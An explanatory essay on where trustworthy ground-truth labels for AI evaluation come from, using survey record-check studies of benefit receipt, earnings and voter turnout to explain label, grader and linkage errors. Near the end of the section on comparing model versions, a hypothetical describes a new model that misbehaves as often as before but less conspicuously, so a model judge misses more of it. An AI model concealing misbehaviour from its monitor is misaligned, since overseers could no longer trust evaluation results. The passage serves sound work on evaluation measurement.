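# Where trustworthy ground truth for evaluating AI systems comes from

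## What ground truth means and how record-check studies test it

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system compares the system's output with an answer that somebody has recorded as correct, called the reference label or gold-standard label. The procedure that decides whether the output matches the label is the grader. Some graders are people and some are short programs. A language model that grades outputs or writes labels is called a model judge. Errors in the labels or the grader lead to errors in the scores, so an evaluator has to know where the labels came from and how far to trust them. Survey researchers have faced the same problem for decades. They ask people about benefits, jobs or earnings, look up the same people in official records, and find that both the answers and the records contain mistakes, often in predictable directions. Their methods can be applied, with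 some changes, to the labels used in AI evaluations.

### A correct answer marked wrong

RuleArena Tax is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with reference labels. A language model receives a taxpayer's figures and the instructions of a tax form, and must calculate the tax owed or the refund due. In one case, the instruction for line 22 is to subtract line 21 from line 18 and, "If zero or less, enter -0-". Line 18 is 7,102 and line 21 is 8,192, which gives -1,090, so the filer should enter 0. The other taxes, less payments, come to 703, so the taxpayer owes $703. The benchmark's reference label was a refund of $387, because the program that computed it carried -1,090 forward. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, traced the fault and showed that the grader rejected the correct answer.

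A rejected output can therefore mean that the reference label is wrong (as here), that the grader is wrong, or that the output itself is wrong. The grader was wrong in a similar tax task from LegalBench, a collection of legal-reasoning tests. The label was $259,487 and a model's answer began with $259,487.13, but the scoring code deleted the decimal point, read the answer as 25,948,713 and rejected it. Xiao and Cai restored the missing zero in RuleArena Tax, which changed 27 of 300 labels, and rescored the same responses from three models. The best of the three still had 39 answers rejected. The correction changed only one line of the form, so some of those 39 rejections may also be due to wrong labels.

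Rescoring narrowed the gap between two of the models in RuleArena Tax from 14 accepted answers to 4. In the LegalBench task, repairs to the scoring code raised each model from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91 on the same responses. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts rejected answers in much the same way, but groups ambiguous questions with wrong reference labels, since a question with no determinate answer cannot have a correct label.

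### Ground truth as a criterion carefully applied

$703 is the right answer only because of the form's instruction. In evaluation, ground truth is the value someone gets by carefully applying a stated criterion, which is a written rule for what counts as correct, including in borderline cases. Dell and Rambachan (2026) define the term this way in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of how economists measure things with AI, and stress that it "does not mean fundamental truth". In their view, human experts have no special standing as labellers. Expert labels, like scientific instruments and administrative data, are useful "insofar as they are auditable implementations of a criterion".

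Under this definition, a bad criterion still yields ground truth if it is applied carefully. Dell and Rambachan accept this and address it by distinguishing construct validity (whether the criterion captures the concept the researcher cares about) from observational validity (whether the labelling procedure follows the criterion).

The running example is economic policy uncertainty. One researcher searches newspapers for articles that contain economic keywords, political keywords and keywords expressing doubt. Another has a language model judge each article, and a third looks only at federal policy. Each count is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one the researcher wants to know, and each may give a different series. Deciding which series is right takes theory, knowledge of the subject, and evidence on whether the measure moves with the quantities it should and stays distinct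 from those it should not. Careful counting alone cannot settle it. It is easier to test whether a procedure applies a given criterion faithfully. Once the criterion is written down, a researcher can apply it with great care to some articles and count how often the quicker procedure gives a different result.

AI evaluations fail both in how they apply a criterion and in the criterion itself. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, has a task in which an agent must tell each manager what some equipment costs in total and whether the budget covers it. The written requirement is sensible, but the grader misapplied it, giving full credit when Xiao and Cai submitted replies that had the right totals but reversed the verdict on the budget. The criterion itself can miss the concept when an evaluator reads a single verdict as a general measure of success. *When Evaluators of AI Agents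 Disagree* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right, and argues that one grader may track these three very differently. Many benchmarks lack even a clear concept. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks rested on a contested definition or on none.

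*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies "criterion validity", a term from psychometrics (the study of mental tests), to AI benchmarks. The term means that a score correlates with some outside measure, such as performance in deployment. It is easily misread as meaning that the written rule is a good one. Labels are also subject to label drift, a change over time in what a label means, how people assign it or whether it is still true. For example, governments reissue tax forms, so an answer that was correct under one year's form may be wrong under the next.

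### The design of a record-check study

Testing faithful application requires cases with two values, one easy to obtain and one measured more carefully. Record-check studies provide these for surveys by linking each person's answers to official records about that person and comparing the two. Marquis and Moore (1990) carried out an early and unusually complete record-check study at the US Census Bureau, reported in *Measurement Errors in SIPP Program Reports*.

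The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) interviews the same households every four months and asks which government benefits each adult received each month. Marquis and Moore took the answers from the first two interviews of the 1984 panel in four states. They then obtained records for eight benefit programs from the agencies that paid the benefits, covering everyone who had received money over a period slightly longer than the survey's. The agencies defined participation in almost the same way as the survey did. Otherwise, a disagreement could simply mean that the question and the record were about different things.

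Matching software then compared names, addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth to attach each agency record to a person in the survey. Linkage error, which means attaching a record to the wrong person or case or failing to find a record that exists, is easily mistaken for misreporting. If the software misses a recipient's record, that person's truthful "yes" looks false, and if it attaches the record to a neighbour, the neighbour's truthful "no" also looks false. After the records were linked, Marquis and Moore compared answers with records for every person and every month.

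Marquis and Moore (1990), in *SIPP Record Check Results*, used a "full" design, which checked both "yes" and "no" answers against records. A partial design might check only people who report a benefit, and so miss recipients who deny having one. Or it might interview only known recipients, and so miss people who claim a benefit they never got. Marquis and Moore write that such partial designs are almost guaranteed to give biased estimates of the error in people's answers.

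Coverage error is a separate bias that arises when some cases had no chance, or a different chance, of receiving a label. About 350 adults in the SIPP sample refused to give a social security number, and the study lost nearly all of them because the researchers could not match them to the records. If refusers also misreport more, the measured error rates are too low. Mathiowetz, Brown and Bound, in *Measurement Error in Surveys of the Low-Income Population*, make the same distinction between errors of observation, where an answer exists and is wrong, and errors of nonobservation, where there is no answer to check.

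Later studies keep the design but improve how surveys are linked to records. In *What leads to measurement errors?*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2024) joined three national surveys to New York State's records of food stamp and cash assistance payments for 2007 to 2012. The Census Bureau first matched each source to a single reference file built from social security data, then replaced the social security numbers with protected keys, which the researchers used to merge the sources. More than 99% of the payment records received a key, as did 91% to 95% of the survey households. The researchers gave extra weight to linked households that resembled the unlinked ones. Because the records covered only New York, if a household had recently moved from another state and truthfully reported food stamps from there, its report was counted as an error.

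### Counting the errors

Each case has two values, so the results fit in a two-by-two table. The table below uses Marquis and Moore's counts for Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit for poor families, in the last month before the second interview.

| | Record: received AFDC | Record: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer: yes | 48 | 11 | 59 |
| Survey answer: no | 46 | 5,107 | 5,153 |
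| Total | 94 | 5,118 | 5,212 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the two values agree, here (48 + 5,107) / 5,212, or 98.9%. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the measure records as non-cases, here 46 / 94, or 49%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it records as cases, here 11 / 5,118, or 0.2%. Accuracy is high even though the survey missed about half of the recipients, because recipients are rare. Recording "no" for every respondent would have given an accuracy of 98.2%.

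Comparing the total number of people who report a benefit with the total in the agency's records, without linking individuals, can miss errors because false positives and false negatives cancel out. The comparison would have exposed a problem for AFDC, which 59 people reported and 94 received. For social security in the same month, the survey counted 1,505 recipients and the records 1,491, a difference of less than 1%. Yet 83 recipients had said they did not receive it and 97 non-recipients had said they did, so 180 answers were wrong. In general, if b is the number of false positives, c the number of false negatives and N the number of cases, a comparison of totals detects only (b - c) / N, while the share of wrong answers is (b + c) / N.

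Errors can also cancel within a single reference label. In another tax benchmark, Xiao and Cai found a reference program that counted a taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer. It still granted two $2,000 exemptions, the correct number, so its answer passed every check of the total.

Case-by-case comparison is reliable only if people are linked to the right records, though. Marquis and Moore listed 109 social security matches they had some doubt about. There were 180 disagreements in a month, so bad links could explain a fair part of the apparent misreporting.

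### Classical and nonclassical error

How much harm measurement errors do depends on what they are correlated with. Economists usually assume, according to *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001), that errors are "classical", meaning unrelated to the true value, to the true values of the other variables in the analysis, and to the errors in those variables. Suppose that four tasks really take a skilled person 10, 10, 20 and 20 minutes, and that a log gives 8, 12, 18 and 22. The errors are -2, +2, -2 and +2, the same for short tasks as for long ones. The logged average is still 15 minutes, and the long tasks still average 10 minutes more than the short ones. Classical error does add noise, which distorts results in a known way. Here it raises the variance of the times from 25 to 29, so an analyst who used the logged times to predict how often a model fails would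 get a slope 14% too shallow.

If the log instead reads 10, 10, 15 and 15 minutes because people lose track during long tasks, the average drops to 12.5 minutes and the difference between long and short tasks is halved. This is nonclassical error, which depends on the true value or on other variables in the analysis. It does not average out, so a log of four thousand tasks would be wrong by the same amount.

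Errors in yes/no labels are always nonclassical, because a wrong label can only be too low when the truth is "yes" and too high when it is "no". *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) states that errors in a binary variable are always negatively correlated with the truth, and *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* adds that such errors bias estimates even when the outcome is the only variable with errors. Suppose that 10% of one group and 4% of another receive the benefit, and that both groups err at the rates in the AFDC table. The survey would then report about 5.3% and 2.2%, and the gap would shrink from 6 points to about 3.

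That calculation assumed equal error rates in the two groups. Unequal rates can create a gap or hide one. The grader for ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, silently dropped any question for which it found no prediction. In Xiao and Cai's runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 had no missing predictions out of 285 and Gemma 4 31B had 53. The original grader scored Haiku at 58.6% and Gemma at 58.0%. Counting missing predictions as failures left Haiku's score unchanged and lowered Gemma's to 47.2%.

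Dell and Rambachan expect the errors of AI labellers to be generally nonclassical, because they stem from the model's architecture and training data and because so many of the outputs are categories. To address this, they favour a validation sample, which is a random set of cases, drawn with known probabilities, that receive the most careful label available. Relying on agreement among several models would be less expensive, but it requires conditional independence, the assumption that, once the true answer is known, one labeller's mistakes don't help predict another's. There is little reason to assume this when the models' training data overlap.

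### From survey respondents to models

The survey case carries over to AI because both involve a cheap report (a respondent's answer or a model judge's verdict), a costly record (an agency's payment file or an expert's ruling under a written rubric), and a link that ties the two to the same case. The link is trivial when both labels sit on the same test item, but as hard to get right as in SIPP when the outcome is in somebody else's files, such as a diagnosis that a hospital confirms months later. AI evaluation differs from the survey case in two ways, the first of which helps the evaluator. A household can't be asked the same question four times and give four fresh answers, but Ansari and colleagues ran models four times on each physics question and averaged the results. Repetition separates chance from stable error, though a model that makes the same mistake every time will look perfectly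 consistent. Assumptions about error can also be tested, since models, in Dell and Rambachan's words, "can be queried, tested, and benchmarked". The second difference works against the evaluator. Nobody trains survey respondents to match the agency's file, but developers can optimise a model against a reference label or a grader, and the model may then learn the label's mistakes. Test questions from public sources can also end up in training data unintentionally. Faulty labels can affect a model's answers even without training. Xiao and Cai adapted a set of 69 bankruptcy problems in which the benchmark supplies some reference values as solved steps. Haiku gave 50 acceptable answers with the original steps, some of which were too low under the adapted task's assumptions, 68 with recomputed steps, and 69 with no steps.

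## How survey answers err when checked against records

About half of the AFDC recipients in Marquis and Moore's check failed to report the benefit. The check covered only one survey, so Marquis and Moore could not separate the effects of the survey's design from the habits of respondents in general. Celhay and colleagues linked three national surveys to the same New York payment records by the same method, so they could better separate the two.

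### Error rates in three surveys

The American Community Survey (ACS), the largest US household survey, reaches people by mail, telephone or home visit and asks about benefits in the past 12 months. The Current Population Survey (CPS), which supplies the official poverty statistics, asks people between February and April about the previous calendar year. SIPP, which interviews people every four months, covers the shortest period. Celhay and colleagues excluded answers that the Census Bureau had filled in for people who skipped the question, so the remaining errors come mostly from respondents.

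| | CPS | ACS | SIPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households linked to the reference file | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Food stamps: false negative rate | 37.3% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Food stamps: false positive rate | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Cash assistance: false negative rate | 59.0% | 58.7% | 45.8% |
| Cash assistance: false positive rate | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The payment records are good enough for this comparison. They list audited payments, and each year's food stamp total is within 1% of official spending. "Cash assistance" combines two programmes, so mixing them up does not count as an error.

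More recent data look no better. Gregory and OʼConnor (2026), in *The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program and Food Security*, linked a CPS supplement to food stamp records from 19 states for 2017 to 2019 and found that 47.3% of participants had said in the survey that they received nothing. Such errors also distort research on what the programme achieves: its estimated effect on food security could reach 38.4% with survey answers alone, against 24.4% with the records.

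### An accurate survey with a biased rate

Suppose 150 of 1,000 households receive food stamps, and all 1,000 answer with the CPS error rates. Of the 150 recipients, 94 report the benefit and 56 do not. Of the other 850 households, about 10 report it by mistake. About 934 answers are correct, an accuracy of 93%. Yet only about 104 households report food stamps, so the survey estimate is 10.4%, about 31% below the true rate of 15%.

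In general, if p is the true share of recipients, FN the false negative rate and FP the false positive rate, the survey reports

p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP.

The share of households that report receiving food stamps equals the true share, p, only when the false negatives and false positives cancel, that is, when p × FN = (1 − p) × FP. At the CPS error rates, this happens when about 3% of households receive food stamps. Below that share the survey would overstate receipt, and above it the survey understates receipt.

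Measured receipt among the same 1,000 households would be 12.2% with the ACS's error rates and 13.4% with SIPP's. An analyst who switched from the CPS to SIPP could therefore see receipt rise by three percentage points even though the households had not changed.

### Why people misreport

Celhay and colleagues tested several explanations at once, using regressions that estimate how each factor changes the probability of an error, holding constant the other factors and household traits such as income, age and education. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of each factor's effect on the probability that a food stamp recipient fails to report the benefit. A dagger marks an estimate that chance alone could explain.

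| Difference between recipients | CPS | ACS | SIPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more month since the last payment | +3.6 | +3.3 | +2.2† |
| One more month of receipt | −1.5 | −1.9 | −5.0 |
| $100 more in benefits per month | −0.7† | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| 10 points more recipients in the ZIP code | −0.8 | −0.1† | +0.9† |
| Among the tenth of households that skipped most other questions | +30.5 | +3.8 | −0.8† |

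Forgetting is the best-supported explanation, because the time since the last payment depends largely on when the interviewer called and so is unlikely to reflect another household trait. Celhay and colleagues calculate that recall accounts for 57% of the gap between the CPS and ACS false negative rates. That estimate depends on an average of 3.5 months since the last payment in the CPS, but their summary table gives 1.5, about the same as in the ACS. The longer figure is more plausible, since CPS interviews start in February and the questions cover payments only through the previous December.

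Work histories show the same pattern. In the validation study for the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), a long-running US survey, researchers asked workers at one large manufacturer the survey's questions and compared their answers with company records. Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, report that the workers mentioned only 34% of 487 spells of unemployment over about two and a half years, even counting spells they placed a month early or late. Workers mentioned 49% of spells from the last eight months and 25% of those from 19 or more months back. They also mentioned longer spells more often, from 25% of one-week spells to 63% of those lasting 29 weeks or more.

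Spell length is a measure of salience, meaning how much an event stands out in a person's mind. Among food stamp recipients, too, those who had received the benefit longer reported it more reliably. Payment size mattered less, and for cash assistance in SIPP, larger payments went with more errors.

People who remember a payment may still misdate it, an error called telescoping that produces false positives. In the ACS, non-recipients who had received food stamps in the year before the survey's 12 months were 0.7 points more likely to report them, compared with an overall false positive rate of 1.1%. In SIPP the increase was 2.0 points. People also misdate later payments. CPS respondents who got cash assistance only after the calendar year in question were 0.6 points more likely to report it for that year. Celhay and colleagues call misdating an important source of overreporting, but only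 about 3% of ACS non-recipients had received food stamps in the earlier year, so by these estimates it explains just a small part of all false positives.

Other people know the answer but hide it because they expect disapproval, just as some claim to have voted when they did not. To measure stigma, Celhay and colleagues used the share of households in the ZIP code that receive the benefit, reasoning that receiving it is less embarrassing where it is common. The effects were small and uneven. In *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (2025), Celhay, Meyer and Mittag returned to the question using smaller neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people. Where the local share of recipients was ten percentage points higher, the rate of unreported food stamps was 0.9 points lower in the ACS and 1.5 points lower in the CPS. Poorer households tend to live where benefits are common, and adjusting for income halved the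 first estimate, but adding many more controls barely changed it. For food stamps, the effect appeared only when an interviewer asked the questions. That fits stigma well, since people filling in a mailed form have nobody to be embarrassed in front of. It also means that stigma is a minor cause of error compared with forgetting.

Poor cooperation has the largest effect in the table. Food stamp recipients in the CPS who skipped the most other questions were 30.5 percentage points more likely not to report receiving food stamps. But they make up only 3% of the households analysed, and the effect is far smaller in the ACS and absent in SIPP.

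### Trade-offs in survey design

Survey organisations try hard to raise response rates. Celhay and colleagues warn that this may lower accuracy, because reluctant households that agree to take part may answer carelessly. Whether the data improve overall depends on how much these households differ from other respondents and how inaccurately they answer. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from people who took part but skipped questions, and the study did not follow households that interviewers had to persuade.

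The effect of interview method is also hard to isolate. In the ACS, food stamp recipients were 8.1 percentage points more likely to leave out the benefit on the telephone than on a mailed form, and 16.4 points more likely in person. But the Census Bureau telephones only people who did not return the form, and visits those it could not reach by telephone. Interviewers may discourage honest answers, or the households that need a visit may report less accurately anyway, and these data cannot separate the two explanations. Letting one household member answer for another raises response and does not seem to reduce accuracy. In SIPP, such answers were about as accurate as the rest.

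Asking for more detail also produces more errors. Asking when a benefit started and stopped over a whole year yields more information than asking whether the household receives it now, but people get more of it wrong. Celhay and colleagues estimate that the CPS would have 16% to 25% fewer false negatives if it asked about the 12 months before the interview, as the ACS does. The CPS has limited room to change because official annual statistics need data for the calendar year. The loss of accuracy can be uneven. The PSID workers left out two thirds of their unemployment spells, but their estimates of total unemployment in each calendar year were roughly unbiased.

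### Earnings and the reliability ratio

Benefit receipt is a yes/no answer. For amounts such as earnings, the usual summary of data quality is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in the reports that reflects real differences between people:

λ = var(true) / (var(true) + var(error)).

If the error is classical, an analyst who uses the reports to predict another variable will on average get λ times the true slope. The shortfall, 1 − λ, is called attenuation. In the earlier example of logged task times, λ was 25/29, or 0.86, so attenuation was 14%.

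Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, estimated the reliability (λ) of reported annual earnings by linking two consecutive years of Current Population Survey answers to the earnings employers had reported to the Social Security Administration. Their sample was 2,924 men and 465 women who headed households. They used the logarithm of earnings, so errors count in proportion to earnings. More than 40% of respondents came within 2.5% of the record, and 12% of men and 14% of women matched it to the dollar. Reliability in 1977 was 0.82 for men and 0.92 for women. For the change in earnings from 1976 to 1977, it was lower, at 0.65 for men and 0.81 for women.

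The sample leans towards good respondents, because the researchers could link only about half of the people they tried to match and dropped anyone who gave inconsistent answers about age or schooling. The records also capped earnings at the maximum taxable wage, which nearly half of the men had reached. Bound and Krueger estimated earnings above the cap by assuming that earnings follow a normal distribution.

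### Why changes are less reliable than levels

The variance of a change is the sum of the two years' variances minus twice their covariance. For men, the true variances were 0.458 and 0.529 and the covariance was 0.382, so the true change had a variance of only 0.223. The error variances were 0.083 and 0.116 and the covariance was 0.039, so the error in the change had a variance of 0.121.

| Men's log earnings | True variance | Error variance | Reliability |
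|---|---|---|---|
| Level in 1977 | 0.529 | 0.116 | 0.82 |
| Change from 1976 to 1977 | 0.223 | 0.121 | 0.65 |

Subtraction removes whatever stays the same from one year to the next. A man who out-earned his neighbour in 1976 usually did so again in 1977, so most of the real difference between them disappears. His reporting error was less persistent, so most of it remains. If the variances are the same in both years, r is the correlation over time of true earnings, and ρ that of the errors, the reliability of the change is

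var(true)(1 − r) / [var(true)(1 − r) + var(error)(1 − ρ)].

Changes are less reliable than levels whenever the true values are more strongly correlated from year to year (r) than the errors are (ρ). For men, r was about 0.78 and ρ about 0.40. Changes would have been even less reliable if the errors had been unrelated from year to year, as analysts often assume.

Reported changes in earnings are more reliable when the interviews are further apart, since true earnings have more time to diverge. In the PSID validation study the interviews were four years apart, and true earnings at the two times had a correlation of only 0.45. Reliability averaged 0.77 for the two levels and was 0.71 for the change. Hourly pay was much less reliable, at about one third, when Bound and colleagues calculated it by dividing reported annual earnings by reported annual hours. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference,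 so the same arithmetic applies as for changes in earnings. True earnings and true hours moved closely together, so dividing one by the other removed most of the real variation while the errors mostly stayed. The workers all belonged to one unionised firm with a narrow range of pay, which lowers reliability even if they answered as carefully as anyone else.

Both studies also found that errors were negatively correlated with true earnings. Men on low pay tended to overstate it and men on high pay to understate it, though among women the correlation was close to zero. These mean-reverting errors narrow the spread of reported earnings, so attenuation is weaker than the simple formula implies. When Bound and Krueger allowed for this, the reliability of reported changes in earnings rose to 0.78 for men and 0.85 for women. Unlike classical error, mean-reverting error also biases analyses in which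 earnings are the outcome. In the PSID validation data, estimates of other variables' effects on earnings could be 10% to 17% too small. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) reports the same negative correlation, errors that persist over time, and reliabilities mostly below 0.70 for changes. Random mistakes in the records would also create a negative correlation, and later researchers have challenged the finding on such grounds.

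### Comparing versions of a model

If an evaluator switches model judges between two tests, part of any change in the score may come from the new judge, as with the analyst who moved from the CPS to SIPP. Keeping the same judge and reference labels removes errors that affect both versions of a system equally, much as persistent errors cancel out of earnings changes, but it doesn't remove errors that affect one version more than the other. Because successive versions tend to perform alike, the remaining errors can hide the small real difference between them.

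Recent benchmarks show that errors in test data can affect how AI systems rank. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, which concerns choosing the meaning a word has in a sentence, the leading systems are within a point of each other, and the few percent of reference labels that are wrong start to determine their order. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026) compares two versions of a set of engineering calculations. Every listed model scored lower on the noisier version, which contained garbled numbers and incomplete questions. GPT-5.2 came first on both, but GPT-5.1 and GLM-5 swapped places. The cleaner version has about half as many questions, so the choice of questions may explain some of the reordering. *JAMMEval* (2026) corrected several Japanese benchmarks for models that read images. Scores then generally varied less from run to run, and small differences between models became easier to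 detect.

Suppose a developer uses a judge with the CPS error rates to find out whether a new version of a model misbehaves less often. If the true rate falls from 15% to 13%, the judge's figure falls from 10.4% to 9.2%. It also falls to 9.2% if the new version misbehaves just as often but less conspicuously, raising the judge's false negative rate from 37.3% to 45.5%. That increase is about as large as the gap between telephone and mail answers in the ACS. The resulting error of 1.2 points could account for the whole apparent improvement, though it would hardly matter to someone asking whether a model misbehaves in a tenth of cases or in half of them.

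## How the records themselves err

The error rates in surveys of benefits and earnings all depend on the assumption that the official record is correct. A long dispute among political scientists about voting shows how much that assumption can matter. In the 2016 US presidential election, about 58.8% of eligible people voted. In the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey held at every presidential election since 1948, 76.0% of respondents said they had voted. In the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), a large online survey, 83.8% did. Enamorado and Imai (2020), in *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, compare these figures and try to explain the gap.

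Researchers usually check survey respondents' claims of having voted through vote validation, which compares them with US states' voter files. These files list who is registered and which elections each person voted in. Researchers count respondents with a recorded vote as voters and everyone else as nonvoters, including people they can't find in the files, so a true claim of having voted can look false if they miss the record.

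### False claims or missing records

Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, attribute the mismatch between reported and recorded voting to false claims by respondents. They checked answers to the 2008 CCES, an election survey, against voter files from all fifty states compiled by the company Catalist. Many people without a recorded vote claimed to have voted, but almost nobody with one denied it. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because it should cause mistakes in both directions, and 98% of the post-election interviews took place within two weeks of the election. Respondents also reported their race, party registration and method of voting accurately, so they seemed to misreport only what made them look like good citizens. The apparent misreporters were educated, partisan and interested in politics, much like real voters.

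Missed records, however, would produce much the same pattern. A failed match can make only true "yes" answers look false. Researchers can check race and party only for people whose records they have found. And voters with missing records would resemble other voters. Ansolabehere and Hersh found better evidence by measuring the quality of registration lists in each county and state. If bad records caused the apparent misreporting, it should be more common where the lists are poor, but list quality hardly predicted it.

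Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2011), in *The Quality of Government Records and Over-estimation of Registration and Turnout*, reached the opposite conclusion. They searched the voter files of six large states for 994 respondents to a separate ANES survey from 2008, using three matching rules. The strictest rule required identical names, addresses and birth dates, and matched 46% of the respondents. A rule that allowed similar names and addresses matched 65%. The loosest also accepted a different address if the birth date was identical, and matched 77%. Official statistics implied that about 88% of comparable people were registered, or 84% after a correction for outdated entries, and 85% of the respondents said they were. Even the loosest rule therefore missed some registered respondents, unless registered people were less willing than others to take part in the survey.

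Voter files can be wrong or incomplete for many reasons. Berent and colleagues obtained theirs more than a year after the election, by which time states had removed some people who had moved or died. Some counties are slow to report who voted, and one in Florida took ten months after the 2004 election. In Pennsylvania, 63% of the people listed as born in 1900 had a birthday of 1 January, probably because officials entered that date when they did not know the real one. Respondents also cause failed matches, for instance by giving a nickname or a post office box. Using the loosest matching rule, Berent and colleagues found about as many people in California's files as the official registration rate implied. In North Carolina they found 58%, although about 90% were registered. The state's files may not have been at fault, because respondents there were more likely than those in the other states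 to withhold their birth date.

### Two errors that cancel

Validated turnout is usually much closer to the official rate than self-reported turnout is, and many researchers have taken this as proof that validation works. In the published version of their study, *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* (2016), Berent, Krosnick and Lupia call this apparent accuracy "likely an illusion". In their example, official turnout is 60%, self-reported turnout is 80% and validated turnout is 65%. The table shows two ways those figures could arise.

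| | Some respondents lie | Researchers miss records |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who say they voted | 80% | 80% |
| Respondents who did vote | 65% | 80% |
| Voters whose record the researchers find | 100% | 81% |
| Validated turnout | 65% | 65% |

In the right-hand column, every respondent tells the truth. Turnout among them is high because people who vote are also more willing to answer surveys about politics. If T is the true turnout among respondents and m is the share of voters whose records the researchers find, validated turnout is T × m, leaving aside matches to the wrong person. With T at 80% and m at 75%, validated turnout would equal the official 60%, but one respondent in five would be a voter wrongly labeled a nonvoter. Because missed records can offset the excess of voters in the sample, a match with the official total cannot show that the individual labels are right.

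### Matching by probability

Enamorado and Imai wanted a matching method that tolerates small discrepancies and that other researchers can inspect. They used probabilistic record linkage to search a national voter file of more than 180 million people for the 4,271 ANES respondents and 64,600 CCES respondents of 2016. Their software compares each respondent with everyone of the same sex in the same state. For each pair it notes how well the first name, last name, age, house number, street name and ZIP code agree. It then estimates how often each field agrees when two entries belong to the same person and how often it agrees by coincidence, and combines the fields by Bayes' rule:

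odds of a match = prior odds × the product, over all fields, of P(agreement | same person) / P(agreement | different people).

Suppose that one pair of records in a million is a true match, and that records of the same person are 1,000 times as likely as records of different people to agree on last name, 100 times as likely to agree on first name, 20 times on age and 1,000 times on ZIP code. A pair that agrees on both names and age then has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of being a true match. If the ZIP codes also agree, the probability rises above 99.9%. If they differ, it falls to 29%, assuming that one true match in five has different ZIP codes because the person moved or a code was mistyped. If the respondent gave no ZIP code, the probability stays at 67%, whereas a rule that required identical ZIP codes would reject the pair. Enamorado and Imai took the most probable match for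 each respondent and weighted any recorded vote by the probability that the match was correct.

Multiplying the fields in this way assumes that they agree or disagree independently. The assumption fails for relatives, because a father and son may share a name and a house. Enamorado and Imai therefore added a clerical review, in which people inspected the matches and rejected implausible ones. In the ANES, 124 of the 284 rejected matches were to someone with the same name in the same household whose age or birthday did not fit.

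| Turnout in 2016 | ANES | CCES |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 76.0% | 83.8% |
| Validated, software only | 63.6% | 54.1% |
| Validated, after clerical review | 58.1% | 48.5% |
| Official | 58.8% | 58.8% |

The review brought the ANES figure close to official turnout but moved the CCES figure further away. Enamorado and Imai attribute this to the quality of the identifying details. The ANES draws its sample from postal addresses, so it has a complete address for every respondent. CCES respondents type in their own details, and 13.5% gave no usable name or no valid home address. A reviewer who sees a name without an address has little to confirm the match and may reject a correct one.

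That explanation is plausible, but "helped" and "hurt" here mean closer to and further from official turnout, the standard that Berent and colleagues reject. The ANES figure of 63.6% could be nearer the truth than 58.1% if voters are more willing than nonvoters to be interviewed and the survey's weights do not fully correct for it. The voter file also includes only 131 million of the about 136.7 million votes officially counted, partly because states and the company that sold the file had already removed people who had moved or died.

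### What the matched nonvoters show

A better test uses only respondents whom the researchers found in the file. Among ANES respondents with no recorded vote in 2016, 34% said they had voted, or 31% after clerical review. In the CCES, about 44% of such respondents said so. Failed matches cannot explain these claims. Berent and colleagues had found that answers and records agreed very well for matched respondents, but most of those respondents had voted. After clerical review, the matched ANES respondents included 2,258 voters and 290 nonvoters, so about 95% of the answers agree with the records even though nearly a third of the nonvoters' answers do not.

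Still, 31% of 290 is only about 90 people. Around 600 ANES respondents said they had voted but had no vote on record after the review, so most of the apparent liars were people the researchers had not matched. Enamorado and Imai attribute more than 90% of the bias in self-reported turnout to false claims, which requires counting those unmatched people as nonvoters. They reason that if matched nonvoters often claim to have voted, unmatched nonvoters probably do too. That is likely, but it does not show how many of the unmatched people were nonvoters. Some of the 90 may be voters whom the software matched to the wrong person.

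Jackman and Spahn (2018), in *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, divided the gap more evenly. The face-to-face part of the 2012 ANES overestimated turnout by at least 13 percentage points. They attributed 6 points to false claims, 4 to nonresponse (nonvoters were less likely to take part) and 3 to mobilisation (being interviewed about the election prompted some people to vote). The mobilised voters reported truthfully and have accurate records, but they no longer represent the public. Enamorado and Imai could not measure mobilisation in 2016, and their evidence on nonresponse mainly concerns people who dropped out between two interviews, not people who refused from the start.

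Some survey respondents claim to have voted when they did not. Estimates of how many depend on what researchers assume about respondents they can't find in voter files, some of whom were never in the files. Pew Research Center cites an estimate that commercial voter files omit at least 11% of adults.

### How wrong links imitate misreporting

A failed match leaves a visible gap, but a wrong link is harder to notice because it supplies a plausible value that belongs to somebody else. Economists ran into this problem with earnings data, where wrong links can create the mean reversion in reported pay that Bound and Krueger, among others, had found, even if every respondent tells the truth. Suppose a woman correctly reports £30,000. If her answer is linked to the record of someone who earned £4,000, she looks like a low earner who overstated her pay, and if it is linked to the record of someone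 who earned £90,000, she looks like a high earner who understated it.

Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, built a statistical model that allows for this. Let ξ be the logarithm of a person's true earnings, which nobody observes, and μ its average. The record r is one of two things:

- ξ, if the link is right
- ζ, another person's earnings, if the link is wrong.

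The survey answer s is one of three:

- ξ, if the answer is exactly right
- ξ + ρ(ξ − μ) + η, where η is an ordinary reporting error
- ξ + ρ(ξ − μ) + η + ω, where ω is an extra error, such as reporting a month's pay as a year's or leaving out a job.

Mean reversion appears as a negative ρ, since people above the average then report too little and people below it too much.

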